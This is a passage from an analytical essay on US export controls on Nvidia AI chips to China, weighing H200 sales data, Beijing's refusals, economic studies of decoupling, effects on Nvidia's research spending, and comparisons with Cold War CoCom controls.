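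The Hong Kong figure is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion. But according to *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion between August and October, and less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. At the same price, $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000 H200s, and that total may also include other chips of the same generation (Financial Express, 2026). Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the stockpile as sold, or the two anonymous sources may have overestimated it.

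On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, but the announcement came a day after BIS restricted renting chips abroad and a week after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia also set up a board committee that week to oversee export compliance. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise told TechCrunch that China had mostly refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped sending them. Even so, licensed sales had been growing until the halt.

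### What both sides had forecast

President Trump said in December 2025 that H200 sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. Officials had come to think that selling China an older generation of chips could slow its push for chip independence while the best chips stayed in the US, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

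Critics expected the chips to add to China's computing power without weakening its chipmakers. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The paper calculated that an H200 cluster gives about 70% as much training computation per dollar as one built from Nvidia's B300s, so a Chinese lab could match an American cluster by paying roughly 50% more. It also argued that American chips would not displace Huawei's, because Huawei could not make enough to meet demand. The House Select Committee on China (2025) made the same point, citing a report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour.

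Only tens of thousands of chips arrived, too few to test either forecast properly. The supporters' forecast depended on Chinese companies switching to Nvidia, and the critics' forecast depended on large deliveries. The critics' ratios also assumed no limit on sales, but the actual rule set one. Where the two forecasts can be compared, the critics' did somewhat better. Huawei raised its prices in 2026 as memory costs rose, and it still seems able to sell everything it makes, so a few hundred thousand H200s would probably have gone to buyers Huawei couldn't serve.

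But the Institute for Progress was wrong about Beijing. It expected China to keep protecting its own chipmakers, yet thought companies would buy many H200s because China had no equivalent chip and had not restricted H200 purchases. Regulators were already discussing limits that month. They had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted, and were considering requiring the companies to buy Chinese chips as well.

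Nvidia made $2.4 billion of sales in China soon after Brookings said in June that American companies had "exactly zero" of the country's AI chip market. The sales disproved that claim, but not Brookings's further claim that American companies had no prospect of regaining their old dominance. China once provided as much as 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth*, and the $2.4 billion was about 2%.

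### Why Beijing refused, and what companies wanted

Trump said China had not bought H200s because it "chose not to". The government did choose that, but Chinese companies apparently still wanted the chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier, CNA reports. Tighter supply could explain some of the increase, but the price could not have tripled without strong demand.

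Brookings suggests four reasons for Beijing's refusal. China may accept weaker AI models now in return for better chips later, much as it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while its own network, UnionPay, improved. Beijing may also distrust Washington, which had allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again within a few months. Brookings also thinks that Chinese companies can work around the shortage, and that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model.

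Mistrust fits the timing best, because Beijing turned against the H20 right after Washington's reversals. The claim that Chinese companies don't need American chips is the weakest of the four, since Beijing seems to have made an exception for training, where Chinese chips are furthest behind. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably under 200,000, but wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference.

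Orders for a weaker chip also suggest strong demand. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia designed the card for workstations, and it complies with American export limits. The companies want it mainly for inference. Total Chinese orders exceed 6 million, twice what Nvidia has reportedly said it could make for the whole world in 2027.

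These orders probably exaggerate what the companies need. One source said Nvidia had told partners to expect only 5–10% of what they asked for. A buyer who wants 10,000 cards and expects to get a tenth of its order has reason to order 100,000. If Nvidia delivers 5–10% of the three companies' orders, they will spend roughly $1.7–3.4 billion rather than $35 billion.

The change in demand since 2025 is more informative than the total. Some big Chinese companies declined to order the RTX 6000D, which Nvidia launched that year, because they thought it was too expensive and hoped that Washington would allow something better. Its price in China has since doubled. The RTX PRO 5500 performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, so better performance can't explain the new enthusiasm. The sources attribute it to fading hopes of better chips and a continuing shortage of computing power, though demand for AI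 services has also grown.

Beijing could still block the cards. It stopped imports of the RTX 6000D in 2025 and moved against a gaming chip, the RTX 5090D V2, in May 2026. An Nvidia spokesperson said outdated American controls and "China's own limit on US imports" were both holding back sales. If Washington lifted every restriction, Chinese purchases would rise by much less than the orders suggest unless Beijing also changed its policy.

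### Studies of many companies

Nvidia is unusual, so its experience is a poor guide to how restrictions affect other suppliers. Economists have looked for average effects by comparing many suppliers before and after the United States restricted their customers.

The best-known study is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines American companies that supplied Chinese firms targeted by export controls. Around the time the controls were announced, an affected supplier's shares fell about 2.5% more than overall market movements would predict. These losses averaged $857 million in market value and totaled about $130 billion. Affected suppliers also borrowed less from banks, made less profit and employed fewer people.

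The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that no control applied to, and the study finds no sign that they found replacements at home or in friendly countries. This suggests that controls reach beyond their legal targets, because a supplier that fears further restrictions may leave the Chinese market early. But most of the evidence predates the present chip shortage. Losing a Chinese customer reduces sales for a supplier with spare capacity, but a supplier with a waiting list can usually sell to someone else.

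Chinese firms are harder to study because the United States tends to list companies that are already advanced and growing. Suppose that listed firms raise their research spending by 40% over three years and similar unlisted firms raise theirs by 25%. The controls may have caused the difference of 15 percentage points, or the listed firms may already have been growing that much faster before they were listed.

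Another problem with patent counts is that they can rise while companies do worse. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, by Han, Jiang and Mei, uses patents to measure how far the two countries' technologies have separated in each field. Greater separation goes with more Chinese patents but lower productivity and market value at Chinese firms. A company that can no longer buy a foreign part may patent its own version, and the patent counts as innovation even if the new part is worse and costs more. The study covers whole fields of technology and mostly the years before the 2022 controls, so it doesn't measure how those controls affected AI chipmakers. But it suggests caution when a rise in Chinese patents is the main evidence that the controls backfired.

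### Have lost sales cut American research?

Huang estimated the revenue lost to the H20 ban at up to $15 billion. Buntz (2025), in *Nvidia calls U.S. GPU export controls a 'failure'*, calculates that that revenue would have produced $10.9 billion of gross profit, 1.26 times Nvidia's research budget for the financial year 2024. The comparison makes the loss sound like a threat to American research.

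Nvidia's accounts give little support to that fear. In the financial year to January 2026, which included the ban, its revenue rose 65% to $216 billion. Its operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, rose 42%. The $10.9 billion is about 8% of the operating profit it reported that year. The clearest damage was to its gross margin, which fell 4.2 percentage points, about half of that because of the H20 charge.

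Spending then grew faster. Between May and July 2026, Nvidia's operating expenses were 54% higher than a year before, and it told investors to expect no revenue from Chinese sales of data-centre processors in the next quarter. Such growth would be unlikely if Nvidia were cutting research because of lost Chinese sales. It's impossible to tell from the accounts whether spending would have risen even faster with China open, but Nvidia made an operating profit of $64 billion between May and July, so it was not short of money for research.

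The shortage of chips explains much of this, since other buyers will take most of the chips Nvidia doesn't send to China. The Vanguard USA reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November limit on renting could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44–62 billion, or 10–14% of revenue at the current rate. Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue because so many other buyers are waiting. She had an interest in calming investors, but the growth in sales since the H20 ban supports her claim.

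Companies set their research spending partly by how large they expect their future market to be. If Nvidia thinks it has lost China for good, it may invest less in the 2030s, when chips could be plentiful and a bigger market would matter more. Losing China could hurt suppliers that can't sell everything they make, such as makers of ordinary chips, much sooner. The claim that export controls deprive American research of money is wrong about Nvidia so far, but more plausible for weaker companies or in a slower market.

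### The Cold War controls

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods and had to approve one another's exceptions. These controls lasted long enough for historians to study their effects over decades.

The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing. At the end of the 1960s its leaders decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which IBM had first delivered in 1965. The first copies appeared in about 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying kept Soviet chipmakers behind, because each design was out of date before they could produce it in quantity. But he also blames political interference, dependence on military customers and the lack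 of an international supply chain. CoCom contributed to the lack of a supply chain, but the other two problems were the Soviet Union's own. Nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained if Moscow had been free to buy from IBM.

Soviet agents also evaded the controls, buying and stealing a great deal of Western equipment. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. A few machines were enough to do harm. Chipmaking equipment poses a similar risk, since one EUV machine could make chips for years. The risk applies less to AI chips, because a developer needs tens of thousands of them.

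In *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno argues that CoCom worked better when the United States applied the rules consistently to its own exporters. In the 1970s the US government asked for many exceptions while urging its allies to be strict. The Netherlands and Japan could make the same complaint about the H20 and H200 reversals. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1987 that export controls were costing the American economy about $9 billion a year, mostly through lost sales to other Western countries, where buyers could choose suppliers with simpler rules.

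Like the Soviet Union, China depends on foreign chipmaking tools and is willing to pay for replacements. In most other ways it is much better placed to withstand controls. The Soviet chip industry had few civilian customers, while China's earns money to improve from phones, cars and computers sold around the world. Chinese engineers read the same research as American ones, and many trained alongside them. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, and it trades so much with America's allies that strict controls cost them far more than an embargo on Moscow did. But AI hardware improves faster than anything Soviet planners had to keep up with, so a country that copies last year's chip falls behind sooner.
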